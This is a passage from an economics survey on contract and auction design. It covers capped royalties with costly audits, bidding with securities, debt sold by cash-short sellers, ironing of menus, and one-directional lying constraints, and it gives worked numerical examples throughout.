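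The agreement between Cardiva and Interventional Therapies has much of this structure. But the seller in the model audits every report below the cap, while Interventional Therapies could choose whether to audit. The 5% rate is also left unexplained, because the seller in the model always charges the highest rate allowed, and Ball and Pekkarinen take that limit as given.

### The two regularity assumptions

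The argument so far gives an upper limit on profit, found by choosing the best allocation and audits for each type separately. To show that the seller can reach it, Ball and Pekkarinen assume that, for each bidder,

- (a) φμ(θ, π) − c is *single-crossing from above* in θ and in π, and
- (b) ψ(θ) is strictly increasing in θ.

A function is single-crossing from above if, as its argument increases, it never becomes positive after being zero or negative, and it stays negative once it is negative. This is different from the single-crossing condition on the indifference curves of two types. If an audit isn't worth its cost for some type at some income, it isn't worth it for a higher type at that income or for the same type at a higher income. Assumption (b) is Myerson's regularity condition applied to the new virtual value.

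Both assumptions hold for a broad family of distributions, including both examples above. In this family, a buyer's income rises at a constant or diminishing rate with the sum of his signal and independent luck, and the hazard rate of the signal never falls. The assumptions then hold once we rescale the signal to equal expected income.

### Why nobody gains by lying

If the winner reports an income below π*(θ), the seller audits him and he pays the royalty on his true income, up to the cap. If he reports π*(θ) or more, he pays the full cap. He therefore can't do better than tell the truth. He is indifferent between all reports below the threshold, because the slope limit prevents the seller from fining him for lying. If she audited with any probability below 1, he would gain by understating his income.

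This step depends on the income part of assumption (a), which ensures that the seller audits every report below a threshold and none above it. If audits were worthwhile at high incomes but not at low ones, the payment in the type-by-type solution would be flat at low incomes and then rise. The seller couldn't collect the higher payments, because high earners would report a low income, which she wouldn't audit.

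For the type report, the earlier test for truthful menus requires that a buyer's stake in each dollar, q(1 − s), never fall as his type rises. Under assumption (b), a bidder who reports a higher type is at least as likely to win, so q never falls. Under the part of assumption (a) that concerns types, the audit threshold never rises with the type. A higher type therefore pays royalties over no wider a range of incomes, so s never rises at any income and the menu passes the test.

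A bidder might also misreport both his type and then his income. This doesn't help either, because the argument about income reports applies to whatever contract he has chosen. However, a bidder who misreported his type may earn an income that the reported type could never have earned. The mechanism doesn't accept a report of that income, so his best choice is to report the closest income that it does accept.

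None of these steps depends on what the other bidders do, so each bidder can report truthfully without predicting his rivals' behavior. He also never expects to lose by taking part. The seller earns as much from this simple mechanism as from any other that satisfies the slope limit.

### Cheaper audits, steeper royalties and better buyers

Cheaper audits or a higher slope limit raise virtual values and audit thresholds, so the seller sells more often and charges royalties on more income. The single-buyer example shows the effect of the audit cost, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

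| Audit cost | Lowest type served | Up-front price with royalty | Flat fee | Types who pay royalties | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Not needed | All | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.167 | 0.583 | 1.833 | Up to 2.5 | 1.292 |
| 0.5 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 1.667 | Up to 2 | 1.167 |
| 0.75 or more | 1.5 | Not offered | 1.5 | None | 1.125 |

Even when audits are free, the buyer keeps half a million dollars of rent, because the seller can take only half of each extra dollar. If she could take every dollar and audits cost $250,000, she would earn $1.766 million. She would charge nothing up front for a 100% royalty contract and offer a flat fee of $2.75 million to buyers who wanted to avoid the royalty.

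Audit thresholds depend on the audit cost and the slope limit only through their ratio, c/φ. Suppose the audit cost in the original example doubles to 0.5 million and the slope limit doubles to 1. Buyers up to type 2.5 still pay royalties, because audits recover twice as much rent at twice the cost. But the seller now serves every type and earns 1.563 million, up from 1.292 million.

Differences in audit costs between bidders affect who wins. Suppose two bidders' types are each spread evenly from 1 to 3 million, and both bidders have a slope limit of 1/2. An audit costs 250,000 dollars for a local bidder and 750,000 for a foreign one. A local bidder of type 2 million has a virtual value of 1.25 million. The foreign bidder, whom the seller never audits, beats this local bidder only with a type above 2.125 million. Ball and Pekkarinen predict that foreign licensees will face lower royalty caps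 if they are more expensive to audit.

A better pool of buyers can change the terms offered to a buyer who has not changed. Suppose types in the single-buyer example are spread evenly from 1 to 4 million instead of from 1 to 3 million, with the audit cost and slope limit unchanged. The seller now turns away types below 1.5 million and charges royalties to types from 1.5 to 3.5 million. A buyer of type 1.3 million can no longer buy, and one of type 2.6 million pays a royalty instead of a flat fee. There are more types above each of them, so serving them creates larger rents. The same effect occurs whenever h rises at every type while each type's income prospects stay the same.

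### The same shape as debt

If the slope limit is 1, a capped royalty is a debt contract. Townsend's model was the first in the literature on *costly state verification*, which explains why borrowers and lenders use debt. The lender audits only if the borrower doesn't repay in full, and economists interpret the audit as bankruptcy. Townsend's model also covers insurance with a deductible, where customers file claims only for large losses.

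Gale and Hellwig (1985) showed in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts* that debt is the best contract for an entrepreneur who borrows to invest. Attar and Campioni go through the proof in *Costly State Verification and Debt Contracts*. Borrowers who avoid an audit must all repay the same amount. A borrower who earns less than that amount can't repay it, so the lender has to audit him and takes everything that remains after the cost of the audit.

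Taking everything from a bankrupt borrower lets the lender audit less often. Suppose his income is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 million dollars and she must collect 3.2 million on average, before audit costs. If she takes everything when he can't repay in full, she can set the repayment at 4 million and audits him 40% of the time. If she takes only half, the repayment has to rise to 5.33 million and she audits him 53% of the time. Gale and Hellwig found that, even under the best contract, entrepreneurs invest less than they would without the information problem if there is any chance of a costly bankruptcy.

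Ball and Pekkarinen's seller audits only to reduce the buyer's information rents, so she never checks the highest types, even if they turn out to earn very little. The buyer can pay cash up front and is risk-neutral, so a seller who knew his type would charge him his expected income and never audit. By contrast, Gale and Hellwig's borrower needs outside money and can repay only what he has, so the lender must rely on his future income and audits him if he fails to repay. In Townsend's model, payments vary with income because the parties want to share risk.

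Two earlier models also combine audits with private information held before the contract is signed. In Choe's 1998 model, as described by Attar and Campioni, a borrower knows privately whether his project is good or bad. The lender finances good projects with ordinary debt and pays the borrower something for admitting that a project is bad, much like a manager's golden parachute. In *Debt contracts with ex-ante and ex-post asymmetric information*, Carlier and Renou (2006) found that the best menu distinguishes less between borrowers as monitoring becomes more expensive. The same happens in the single-buyer example, where the menu shrinks to one price once an audit costs 750,000 dollars.

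Random audits are a serious problem for the older explanation of debt. Townsend showed that they can beat his own best contract. In his example, the borrower has either a high or a low income, and the contract requires an audit whenever he reports the low one. A borrower with a high income would lose everything if an audit caught him lying, so auditing low reports slightly less often still deters him and costs less. Mookherjee and Png (1989) went further for risk-averse borrowers. As Attar and Campioni explain, the best contract that always leaves the borrower something has no bankruptcy threshold. The lender audits every suspect report at random and rewards borrowers when an audit shows they told the truth.

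In Ball and Pekkarinen's model, the seller gains nothing from random audits because the slope limit stops her from offsetting rarer audits with larger penalties. The royalty cap therefore depends on the assumption that penalties can't be steep.

The need for commitment may be less of a problem, at least for debt. Villamil (2005), in *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt*, describes a model she developed with Krasa in which the parties can renegotiate and the lender decides afterwards whether to enforce the contract. Debt is still the best contract in this model, even if random monitoring is possible, because it reveals so little information that the parties have less reason to renegotiate. Ball and Pekkarinen assume full commitment, so their result doesn't show whether royalty caps would also survive renegotiation.

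## Why do the contracts change when income is public?

When income is public, the seller doesn't have to audit low reports, so she can take her share from high incomes instead. This usually leaves the buyer less rent, because a better buyer's advantage shows up mostly at high incomes. As before, something has to stop her from taking all the income. In one model, the winner has to make an investment that the seller can't reimburse, and in another, the seller needs cash now.

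### Bidding with shares, debts and options

In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, bidders offer securities instead of cash. The seller first picks a family of contracts, such as debt contracts or equity shares, ordered so that a higher bid is worth more to her no matter who makes it. In a second-price auction, the winner pays with the security that the runner-up offered.

In the earlier example, the project costs the winner 1 million dollars. Suppose Bob's project is equally likely to earn anything from 0 to 6 million, and Alice's anything from 0 to 8 million, so Bob expects to earn 3 million and Alice 4 million. Each raises the bid until the income they expect to keep just covers the investment. If they bid in shares, Bob offers two thirds of his income, because he expects the remaining third to be 1 million. Alice can offer three quarters. She wins and pays two thirds of her own income, so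 she expects to pay 2.67 million.

| Form of bids | Bob's bid | Alice expects to pay (millions) | Alice's rent (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 2 million | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Debt | The first 2.54 million of income | 2.13 | 0.87 |
| Shares | Two thirds of income | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| Call options | All income above 1.10 million | 2.97 | 0.03 |

Each of Bob's four bids would cost him 2 million on average. Alice expects to earn more, so any bid whose payment rises with income would cost her more than it would cost him. The difference is largest for the options, which require payment only at the high incomes she is more likely to reach.

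DeMarzo and colleagues call this property *steepness*. One family of contracts is steeper than another if, whenever some type would expect to pay the same under a contract from each, the expected payment rises faster with the type under the first family's contract. Among contracts that satisfy double monotonicity and limited liability, call options are the steepest and debt is the flattest. Steeper families earn the seller more, by the argument in the table. The runner-up always bids away his whole surplus, and the winner pays more than the runner-up would have, with the difference growing with steepness.

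DeMarzo and colleagues show that first-price and second-price auctions earn the same if bids are in cash or shares, but a second-price auction earns more if bids are in debt, and a first-price auction earns more if they are in options. In a second-price auction, a bidder doesn't know what the runner-up will offer, so he effectively expects to pay an average of several contracts. An average of shares is another share. An average of two call options starts to pay at the lower strike price and reaches its full slope only at the higher one, so it is flatter than a single option of the same value. An average of debts is steeper than a single debt of the same value.

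The seller does worst if she lets bidders offer any security they like and then picks the most attractive offer. Strong bidders then prefer flat contracts, because a steep one would cost them more than it would cost the weaker bidders they want to outbid.

The seller in these auctions doesn't design a contract for each type, so she has no type-by-type solution to check. Instead, she needs better bidders to bid more. Double monotonicity ensures this in a second-price auction if everyone has to invest the same amount, because a better bidder then keeps at least as much income under any given contract and has the same cost to cover.

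### When better projects cost more

Che and Kim (2010), in *Bidding with Securities: Comment*, drop the assumption of equal costs. They suppose that a project with a higher return also requires a larger investment, and find that this reverses the ranking.

Suppose Alice's project now costs 3 million dollars and is equally likely to earn anything from 0 to 12 million, while Bob's is unchanged. Alice's project still has the higher expected profit, 3 million against Bob's 2 million. But she has to keep half of her income to cover her costs, so she can offer only half, and Bob outbids her by offering two thirds of his.

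| Form of bids | Winner | Seller expects to receive (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Alice | 2.00 |
| Debt | Alice | 2.27 |
| Shares | Bob | 1.50 |
| Call options | Bob | 0.51 |

Steep securities take the most from the bidder with the highest income, who is no longer the bidder best able to pay. The seller therefore ends up with the worse project and a small claim on it. Debt still beats cash here, so some steepness can help as long as the better project wins.

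Sogo, Bernhardt and Liu, in *Endogenous Entry To Security-Bid Auctions*, find that steep securities encourage people to bid, even though they leave winners with less, when bidding is costly and bidders know their valuations before deciding whether to enter. The seller sets a minimum bid with a fixed expected value. The weakest bidder who enters wins only if nobody else enters, and he then pays this minimum. A steep minimum bid costs him less than a flat one of the same average value, because his prospects are worse than those of the other entrants.

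### A seller who needs cash

In Figueroa and Inostroza's model, a seller who is short of cash deals with a single investor, such as a venture capital fund. She values a dollar of future income at δ < 1, while the investor values it at a full dollar. Without private information, she would therefore sell him the whole asset.

She offers a menu of claims on the asset's income, each with a cash price, and keeps whatever income the claim doesn't cover. The income she keeps corresponds to the royalty in the earlier models. Limited liability and double monotonicity both apply. The model also assumes the *monotone likelihood ratio property*, which means that for any two incomes, a higher type makes the higher income more likely relative to the lower one. This property is stronger than first-order stochastic dominance.

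The simplest version has two equally likely types. The low type's asset is equally likely to earn anything from 0 to 1 million dollars, and the high type's anything from 1 to 2 million. Suppose δ is 0.5. The seller could offer the low type 55.6% of the asset's income, which he values at 278,000 dollars. But the high type values the same share at 833,000, so she would have to leave him a rent of 556,000. If she can only sell shares, she does better to sell the low type nothing and charge the high type 1.5 million for the whole asset. She then averages 875,000 dollars, including the value to her of an unsold asset.

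Debt works much better. A promise of the first 333,000 dollars of income is also worth 278,000 to the low type. The high type is certain to collect it in full, so he values it at 333,000 and needs a rent of only 56,000. The seller can sell this debt to the low type and sell the whole asset to the high type for 1.444 million, for an average of 917,000.

The seller can likewise replace any claim held by the low type with a debt that the low type values equally. The debt pays more at low incomes and less at high ones, so the high type, who is more likely to have a high income, values it less than the original claim. The high type's rent therefore falls, and nothing else changes. This is the steepness argument again, since giving the buyer the flattest claim leaves the seller with the steepest one.

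With more than two types, replacing every claim with debt this way can tempt lower types to take a higher type's contract, because they like the debt better than the claim it replaced. Figueroa and Inostroza solve this in two steps. They first find the debt that each type values as much as his original claim. Then, wherever a type's debt is smaller than that of some lower type, they give him the lower type's contract at the lower type's price. The seller gains from this change as well, because she had been selling too little to buyers who valued the asset more. Any menu that includes something other than debt therefore earns less than some menu of debts whose size never falls as the type rises.

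Such a menu is truthful by the retained-slope condition. The buyer keeps every dollar up to the face value of his debt and nothing above it, so a higher type with a larger debt keeps at least as much of every dollar.

Nachman and Noe also found that debt was best, but in their model the seller was the informed party. An informed seller is tempted to overstate the asset's prospects, while an informed buyer is tempted to understate them. Selling debt weakens both temptations because debt's value depends little on good prospects.

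### How much debt to sell to each type

To find the best menu type by type, consider a single dollar of income, the one the asset earns just after reaching y. Type θ collects it with probability 1 − G(y|θ), and it is worth 1 − δ more to him than to the seller. But selling it to him also raises the rents of higher types, who are more likely to collect it. The seller should sell him the dollar if

(1 − δ)(1 − G(y|θ)) ≥ h(θ)(−∂G(y|θ)/∂θ).

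After dividing both sides by 1 − G(y|θ), the right side is h(θ) times the proportional increase in the chance of collecting the dollar when the type rises slightly. The monotone likelihood ratio property makes this proportional increase larger at higher incomes. The seller therefore sells every dollar up to some face value D(θ) and keeps the rest as a call option.

The type-by-type solution is truthful only if D(θ) never falls as the type rises. Figueroa and Inostroza ensure this by assuming the monotone hazard rate condition, so that h never increases, and by assuming that 1 − G is *log-concave* in the type, so that its proportional increase never gets larger as the type rises. A dollar that is worth selling to one type is then worth selling to every higher type. The second assumption holds if income is the type plus independent luck and the likelihood ratio property holds. If the assumptions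 fail, the best menu still consists of debts, but the seller may have to pool some types.

We can apply the rule to the buyer from the audit example, whose type is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3 million dollars. Luck adds or subtracts up to 1 million. If δ is 0.5, types below 2 million buy only the income they are certain to earn. Higher types buy debt with a face value of 3θ − 5. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

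| Buyer's expected income | Face value | Price | Chance that income falls short | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.656 | 25% | 0.031 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.125 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 3 | 4 (the whole asset) | 2.5 | 100% | 0.5 |

The seller earns 1.583 million on average. If she could only sell shares, her best menu would be a single price of 2 million for the whole asset, and she would earn 1.375 million.

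### Why a better-informed buyer can help the seller

In this model, the seller can gain when the buyer has better private information, because the income she contracts on is then also a better signal of what he knew. Normally, one would expect a better-informed buyer to keep more rent.

Suppose luck in the last example adds or subtracts at most half a million dollars instead of 1 million, so the buyer can predict his income more accurately. The seller's profit from her best debt menu rises from 1.583 million to 1.771 million. If luck plays no part, she earns the full 2 million by offering debt of any size at a price equal to its face value. A buyer who knows that his asset will earn 2.3 million loses money on a larger debt and gains nothing from a smaller one, so he is willing to buy a debt of exactly 2.3 million. Her profit from selling shares is 1.375 million in all three cases, because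 the value of a share depends only on expected income.

If we hold the menu fixed, better information has two effects. First, it makes debt more valuable to each type. The holder of a debt loses when income falls short of the face value but gains nothing when income exceeds it, so he benefits when income depends less on luck. The seller can therefore create more value by selling him debt. Better information would make a call option less valuable to its holder.

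The second effect, on rents, can be positive or negative. An extra dollar of type raises income by a dollar, but this helps the buyer only if income would have fallen short of the face value, so a contract's rent slope is the probability of a shortfall. Reducing luck makes a shortfall less likely for low types, who hold small debts, and more likely for high types, whose debts exceed their expected income. Figueroa and Inostroza find that better information therefore tends to lower the rents of low types and raise those of high types.

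They prove that the seller gains overall if her best menu restricts low types severely enough, as it does in the example. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they do not claim that every seller should look for the best-informed investor.

The paper cites venture debt as evidence, with an estimate that about a third of companies with venture capital use debt to raise funds. This suggests that most don't, whereas the model predicts debt for every investor except the most optimistic. The model also leaves out the coaching that venture capitalists provide, and an investor whose payout is capped has less reason to help a company become very successful.

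### Call options and capped royalties

Both sellers want to reduce the same rents, but they collect at opposite ends of the income range because one is short of cash and the other has to pay for audits. The cash-short seller keeps all income above a threshold, while the seller who pays for audits takes a fraction of income up to a cap.

The cash-short seller's cost comes from waiting. If she keeps the dollar above income y, she waits for it whenever the asset earns more than y, so her cost is proportional to the probability of that happening, 1 − G(y|θ). This probability shrinks towards zero at the top of the income range, so keeping the highest dollars costs her almost nothing. The other seller pays for an audit whenever the buyer reports an income near y, so her cost is proportional to the density g(y|θ). For both sellers, the benefit is proportional to h(θ)(−∂G(y|θ)/∂θ).

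When income is the type plus independent luck, −∂G/∂θ equals the density, which is why the royalty in the earlier example had no cap. But the ratio of the density to 1 − G rises with income, so the cash-short seller still keeps only the high dollars of income. When audits are free in Ball and Pekkarinen's model, the seller takes the fraction φ of every dollar, so public income alone does not lead to call options.

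In both models, the buyer's retained slope rises with his type. An optimistic investor buys a larger debt, so he keeps more of the high dollars. In the audit model, a buyer with good prospects has a lower royalty cap, so he does too.

### Advances and bonuses

In Sun's model, a firm pays its supplier an advance and a bonus. Income is public here too, in the sense that everyone sees the supplier's measured performance for free. The supplier must borrow whatever working capital the advance doesn't cover, at a cost that rises with the amount, and he can't use the promised bonus as collateral. Better suppliers perform better on average but also have higher costs. By the earlier test, truthful reporting requires a bonus rate that never falls as the supplier's type rises.

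Sun assumes Myerson's regularity condition, but the best contract in the model offers every supplier the same advance and bonus rate. The rate can't fall with the type, so the contract passes the test automatically. Sun argues that a menu of different contracts would do no better, but that argument assumes every type only breaks even, which is inconsistent with the rents that better suppliers earn elsewhere in the model.

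In Sun's numerical example, the advance ranges from 17% to 54% of working capital, depending on the cost of credit. The example is meant to show how far the firm should limit the advance to leave room for the bonus, but these percentages don't measure a trade-off between liquidity and screening. The lowest type in the example has no costs of his own and expects no bonus, so he breaks even when the advance equals his borrowing cost. That cost therefore determines the advance, whatever the bonus rate.

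The profit formula also subtracts the advance twice. Without the second subtraction, raising the bonus rate beyond what better suppliers need to cover their costs reduces profit, because it increases their rents and their borrowing. A bonus can still be useful in the model, mainly because an advance large enough to attract the best suppliers would overpay all the others.

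## When does type-by-type optimisation fail, and how is it repaired?

With linear royalties, type-by-type optimisation fails whenever it gives a higher type a smaller stake in the income, q(1 − s). With cash payments, this can happen only if the allocation falls as the type rises. Royalties can cause it even if every type gets the asset, because the seller may want to waive the royalty for some types and charge it again to higher ones. To repair the menu, she has to iron the stake, choosing the allocation and the royalty together.

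### A royalty that comes back

Suppose a single buyer expects to earn between 1 and 2 million dollars from the asset. There is a three-quarters chance that the buyer expects less than 1.5 million, and types are spread evenly within each half of the range. Luck raises or lowers actual earnings by up to 1 million, with every amount equally likely. The slope limit φ is 1/2, and an audit costs 150,000 dollars.

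In millions of dollars, the inverse hazard rate h(θ) is 5/3 − θ below 1.5 and 2 − θ above it. It falls from 0.667 at θ = 1 to 0.167 just below θ = 1.5, jumps to 0.5, and then falls to zero at θ = 2.

If the seller uses only cash, the type-by-type solution is truthful despite the jump. The virtual value, θ − h(θ), drops from 1.33 million to 1 million at the boundary, but it is positive for every type, so she sells to everyone at 1 million.

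Now let her charge royalties. As in the audit model, an audit recovers φh(θ) in rents, so it is worthwhile if h(θ) is at least 0.3. This holds for types up to 1.367 million, fails from there to 1.5 million, holds again up to 1.7 million and fails for the rest. The virtual value is still positive everywhere, so every type gets the asset. The envelope formula gives these prices:

| Intended buyers (millions) | Up-front price (millions) | Royalty |
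|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.367 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 1.367 to 1.5 | 1.183 | None |
| 1.5 to 1.7 | 0.433 | 50% |
| 1.7 to 2 | 1.283 | None |

The menu offers the same royalty at two prices and the same flat sale at two prices, so nobody pays the higher price for either. Buyers below 1.5 million choose the cheaper royalty contract, and buyers above 1.5 million choose the cheaper flat sale. As a result, types from 1.367 to 1.5 million choose the terms meant for types from 1.5 to 1.7 million, and vice versa. The seller earns 977,000 dollars on average, less than she would with a flat price of 1 million.

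No other up-front prices would help, because the stake falls from 1 to 0.5 at the boundary. The example violates Ball and Pekkarinen's assumption that once audits stop being worthwhile as the type rises, they are not worthwhile for any higher type.

### Where should the royalty stop?

Since everyone gets the asset, a menu of linear royalties is truthful only if the royalty rate never rises with the type. The seller gains nothing from rates between zero and 50%, because audit costs and recovered rent are both proportional to the rate. She therefore only needs to compare menus that charge a 50% royalty up to some cut-off type and no royalty above it.

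The seller has two sensible cut-offs, 1.367 million and 1.7 million. Moving from the lower to the higher extends royalties to types from 1.367 to 1.5 million, where audits cost more than they recover, and to types from 1.5 to 1.7 million. The first group loses her 6,700 dollars per buyer and the second gains her 5,000. The loss is larger, so she stops at 1.367 million and offers a choice between a 50% royalty with 500,000 dollars up front and a flat fee of 1.183 million.

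| Menu | Profit per buyer (dollars) |
|---|---|
| Type-by-type solution, if buyers were truthful | 1,055,400 |
| Type-by-type solution, with buyers choosing freely | 977,100 |
| Flat price of 1 million | 1,000,000 |
| Royalty up to type 1.7 million | 1,048,800 |
| Royalty up to type 1.367 million | 1,050,400 |

A nonlinear royalty might do slightly better, since the exact condition for truthful reporting is looser than the one for linear contracts. But no mechanism that respects the slope limit can exceed the figure in the first row, so the gain is at most 5,000 dollars.

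If the audit cost falls to 125,000 dollars, the cutoff up to which the royalty applies jumps to 1.75 million. The two candidate cutoffs are now 1.417 and 1.75 million, and moving from the lower to the higher loses 2,600 dollars per buyer but gains 7,800. The share of buyers who pay the royalty rises from 55% to 87.5%, and the flat fee rises from 1.183 to 1.375 million.

The switch happens at an audit cost of about 144,300 dollars, where the best cut-off jumps from 1.378 to 1.711 million. Between those two types, ironing replaces h with its average, 0.289. The seller can then apply the type-by-type rule to the ironed h. The types in this range either all pay royalties or none do, depending on whether 0.289 is above or below c/φ.

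### Ironing the allocation and the royalty together

In that example, the seller only had to adjust the royalty, but in general she also has to adjust the allocation. A larger allocation with a royalty can give a buyer the same stake as a smaller allocation without one. At the same up-front price, the buyer is indifferent between the two, but the seller is not.

Write k for the stake and v for what the asset is worth to her if she keeps it. A royalty at rate s requires audits with probability s/φ, so audits cost (c/φ)(q − k) on average. After rents, her expected gain from type θ is

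q(θ − v − c/φ) − k(h(θ) − c/φ).

Truthful reporting requires only that k never fall as the type rises. For a given k, the seller can choose any q from k up to k/(1 − φ), as long as q doesn't exceed 1. She can therefore first find the best allocation q for each stake k, and then iron k.

To see the difference this makes, suppose the asset is worth 1.2 million dollars to the seller, the audit cost is 150,000 dollars and everything else is as before. The type-by-type solution now excludes some buyers:

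| Type (millions) | Type-by-type contract | Stake | Best truthful contract | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.433 | Nothing | 0 | Nothing | 0 |
| 1.433 to 1.5 | Flat fee | 1 | 50% chance, no royalty | 0.5 |
| 1.5 to 1.567 | Nothing | 0 | Asset with 50% royalty | 0.5 |
| 1.567 to 1.7 | Asset with 50% royalty | 0.5 | Asset with 50% royalty | 0.5 |
| Above 1.7 | Flat fee | 1 | Flat fee | 1 |

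On the best menu, types from 1.433 to 1.7 million all have a stake of 0.5 and pay 717,000 dollars up front, but they get two different contracts. Selling for certain instead of half the time creates an extra (θ − 1.2)/2 million of surplus but requires an audit that costs 0.15 million, so it is worthwhile for types above 1.5 million, which is also where the density drops. At that point the royalty rate rises from zero to 50%. Such a rise would have made the earlier menu untruthful, but it is harmless here because the allocation doubles at the same time.

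This menu earns the seller 83,300 dollars more than keeping the asset would. If she ironed the allocation first, she would sell with certainty to everyone above 1.433 million. The royalties would still be in the wrong order, and after correcting them she would gain at most 81,700 dollars. The difference is small, but the seller can't find the better menu by treating the allocation and the royalty as separate problems.

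### If buyers can only understate

So far, the seller has had to deter lies in both directions, but in practice some lies are easy to expose. In *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility*, Krähmer and Strausz (2024) give the examples of a job applicant who exaggerates his skills and then fails a proficiency test, and a buyer who overstates his ability to pay and then can't produce the money. They ask what a principal can achieve if the agent can misreport in only one direction.

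Their agent is a supplier who can exaggerate his costs but not understate them. The equivalent restriction would let our buyer claim to be a lower type but not a higher one. Any allocation is then implementable, because the seller can make a type truthful by paying him enough more than the types he could imitate. Normally this payment might attract those lower types, but here they can't claim to be him.

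Truthful reporting still requires a minimum rent. For cash payments and any two types θ′ < θ, the condition is

U(θ) − U(θ′) ≥ ∫ q̄(x) dx, with the integral running from θ′ to θ,

where q̄(x) is the largest allocation that any type from θ′ to x receives. The function q̄ is the *monotone envelope* of the allocation, the smallest non-decreasing function that is never below it. Where the allocation is at its highest level so far, the envelope equals the allocation and the bound comes from small lies, as usual. Where the allocation has dipped, the most tempting lie is a large one, since the buyer would rather imitate the lower type at the previous peak than his immediate neighbour.

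The proof is harder than this suggests because an allocation can be so irregular that its envelope is above it everywhere. In such cases, Krähmer and Strausz approximate the envelope with step functions that touch the allocation at each jump.

Because the condition is an inequality, revenue equivalence fails. The seller can choose any rents that satisfy it, including larger ones.

In an earlier example, type θ, between 0 and 1, receives the quantity 1 − θ. If buyers can only understate their types, the seller can implement this allocation, but it is expensive. The envelope is 1 everywhere, so type θ needs a rent of θ. His quantity is worth only θ(1 − θ) to him, so the seller has to pay him the difference, θ².

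### When ruling out exaggeration is worth nothing

With linear royalties, the stake replaces the quantity in the bound. In the first royalty example, the asset is worth nothing to the seller and an audit costs 150,000 dollars. If buyers can't overstate their types, the seller can implement the type-by-type contracts that were out of order, with royalties up to 1.367 million and again from 1.5 to 1.7 million. But the stake reaches 1 before the second range starts, so the envelope stays at 1 from then on, and the seller must leave each buyer in that range the same rent as if the buyer paid no royalty.

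The seller must cut the up-front price of the second royalty from 433,000 dollars for type 1.5 million to 333,000 for type 1.7 million. Every buyer in between then expects to pay 1.183 million in total, the same as the flat fee. The second royalty recovers no rent and still requires audits, so her profit is 1,035,400 dollars. She earns more by dropping the second royalty, which brings her back to the menu she would have chosen anyway.

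Krähmer and Strausz prove a general version of this result for cash payments. The rent depends on the envelope, so if the allocation is below its envelope somewhere, the seller can raise it to the envelope without increasing anyone's rent. This creates more surplus as long as the envelope is not above the efficient allocation. Therefore, if the efficient allocation never decreases as the type rises, the seller's best allocation never decreases either. The menu is then the same whether or not buyers can exaggerate, even in cases that need ironing, so the seller would not pay for a test that exposes exaggeration.

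The seller would gain a great deal from a test that exposes buyers who understate their types, because if buyers could only overstate, she could offer the efficient allocation and leave them no rent.

This argument is harder to extend to auctions. With one asset and several bidders, the seller may be unable to raise one bidder's chance of winning without lowering another's. John Moore noted this difficulty in 1984 while studying a single risk-averse buyer. Yoon (2026) solves the problem for bidders with independent types and finitely many possible values in *On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions*. In this setting, a seller earns no more when bidders can only underbid than when they can also overbid.

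Yoon writes each seller's problem as a linear program and compares their *duals*, related minimisation problems whose minimum values equal the highest attainable revenues. The proof converts the ordinary dual's multipliers on the monotonicity constraints into multipliers on the envelope constraints without changing the objective value. Myerson's problem can therefore also be stated without requiring a monotone allocation. The seller chooses any feasible allocation and subtracts rents based on its envelope. Yoon leaves continuous types open.

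### When higher types cost more to serve

Ruling out exaggeration can help if the buyer's type also affects the cost of serving him, a case economists call *interdependent* preferences. Yang (2022), in *Costly Multidimensional Screening*, gives an insurance example with two equally likely types. A low-risk customer values full insurance at 2 and costs the insurer nothing. A high-risk customer values it at 3 and costs the insurer 4.

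It is efficient to insure only the low-risk customer, but he values insurance less than the high-risk customer does. With cash payments alone, the insurer can't sell to him without also attracting the high-risk customer. The best it can do is break even by selling to both at a price of 2.

Now suppose nobody can falsely claim to be high-risk, perhaps because the insurer requires a medical certificate. The insurer can sell full insurance for 2 and pay certified high-risk customers 1 to stay uninsured. They accept because they would gain only 1 by buying. The insurer earns 0.5 on average. Without the certificate, low-risk customers would claim the payment too.

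The insurer's allocation falls as the type rises, and raising it to the envelope would mean insuring the high-risk customer at a loss. Krähmer and Strausz find that such a case can arise only with strong interdependence. The principal gains from ruling out exaggeration if the ironed allocation is above the efficient one for some range of types, and every optimal allocation is then non-monotone. If serving the high-risk customer costs 2.5 instead of 4, insuring both customers is efficient and the certificate has no value.

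Krähmer and Strausz do not fully resolve the intermediate case, in which the efficient allocation and the type-by-type solution both decrease somewhere but the ironed allocation stays below the efficient one. Their examples show that the principal may or may not gain.

### When better types have better alternatives

The second exception arises when an agent's alternative to the contract depends on his type. Krähmer and Strausz use Lewis and Sappington's 1989 model, in which a firm buys from a supplier who privately knows his cost. Suppliers with lower costs also earn more elsewhere.

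Such a supplier has *countervailing incentives*. He may exaggerate his cost so that the firm pays him more for each unit, or understate it to suggest that he has a valuable alternative and needs more pay to take part.

Suppose x units are worth 3x − x²/2 to the firm, and the supplier's cost per unit, θ, is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. He can earn 3 − 2.25θ − 0.25θ² elsewhere. If he can lie in both directions, his profit must fall at rate x as his cost rises, but his alternative falls at an increasing rate. The firm can therefore hold only the type with a unit cost of 0.5 to his alternative. It also makes most suppliers with higher costs produce too much, because this makes their profits fall faster and brings them closer to their alternatives. A supplier with a unit cost of 0.75 makes 2.5 units instead of the efficient 2.25. The supplier with the highest cost still earns 0.125 more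 than he could elsewhere.

If suppliers can't understate their costs, the firm can make their profits fall with cost as fast as it likes. Without changing any quantities, it can cut the pay of every supplier with a cost above 0.5 until he earns no more than his alternative. It then has no reason to make him overproduce. Krähmer and Strausz show that the firm always gains from ruling out understatement in this model.

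The firm can gain further from a non-monotone allocation, even though the efficient quantity always falls as the cost rises. In the best monotone contract for this example, suppliers with costs above about 0.39 earn only the value of their alternatives. Suppliers with costs just below that level earn more, because they could claim a slightly higher cost and produce the quantity assigned to it. If the firm cuts the quantities assigned near this level, exaggerating costs becomes less attractive, so the firm can reduce the rents of all the lower-cost suppliers.

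The smaller quantities also reduce surplus, and for a small cut this loss is similar in size to the saving in rents. Krähmer and Strausz prove that the saving is larger if the density of costs never falls as the cost rises, which is true of the even spread in this example.

### Queues and stairs

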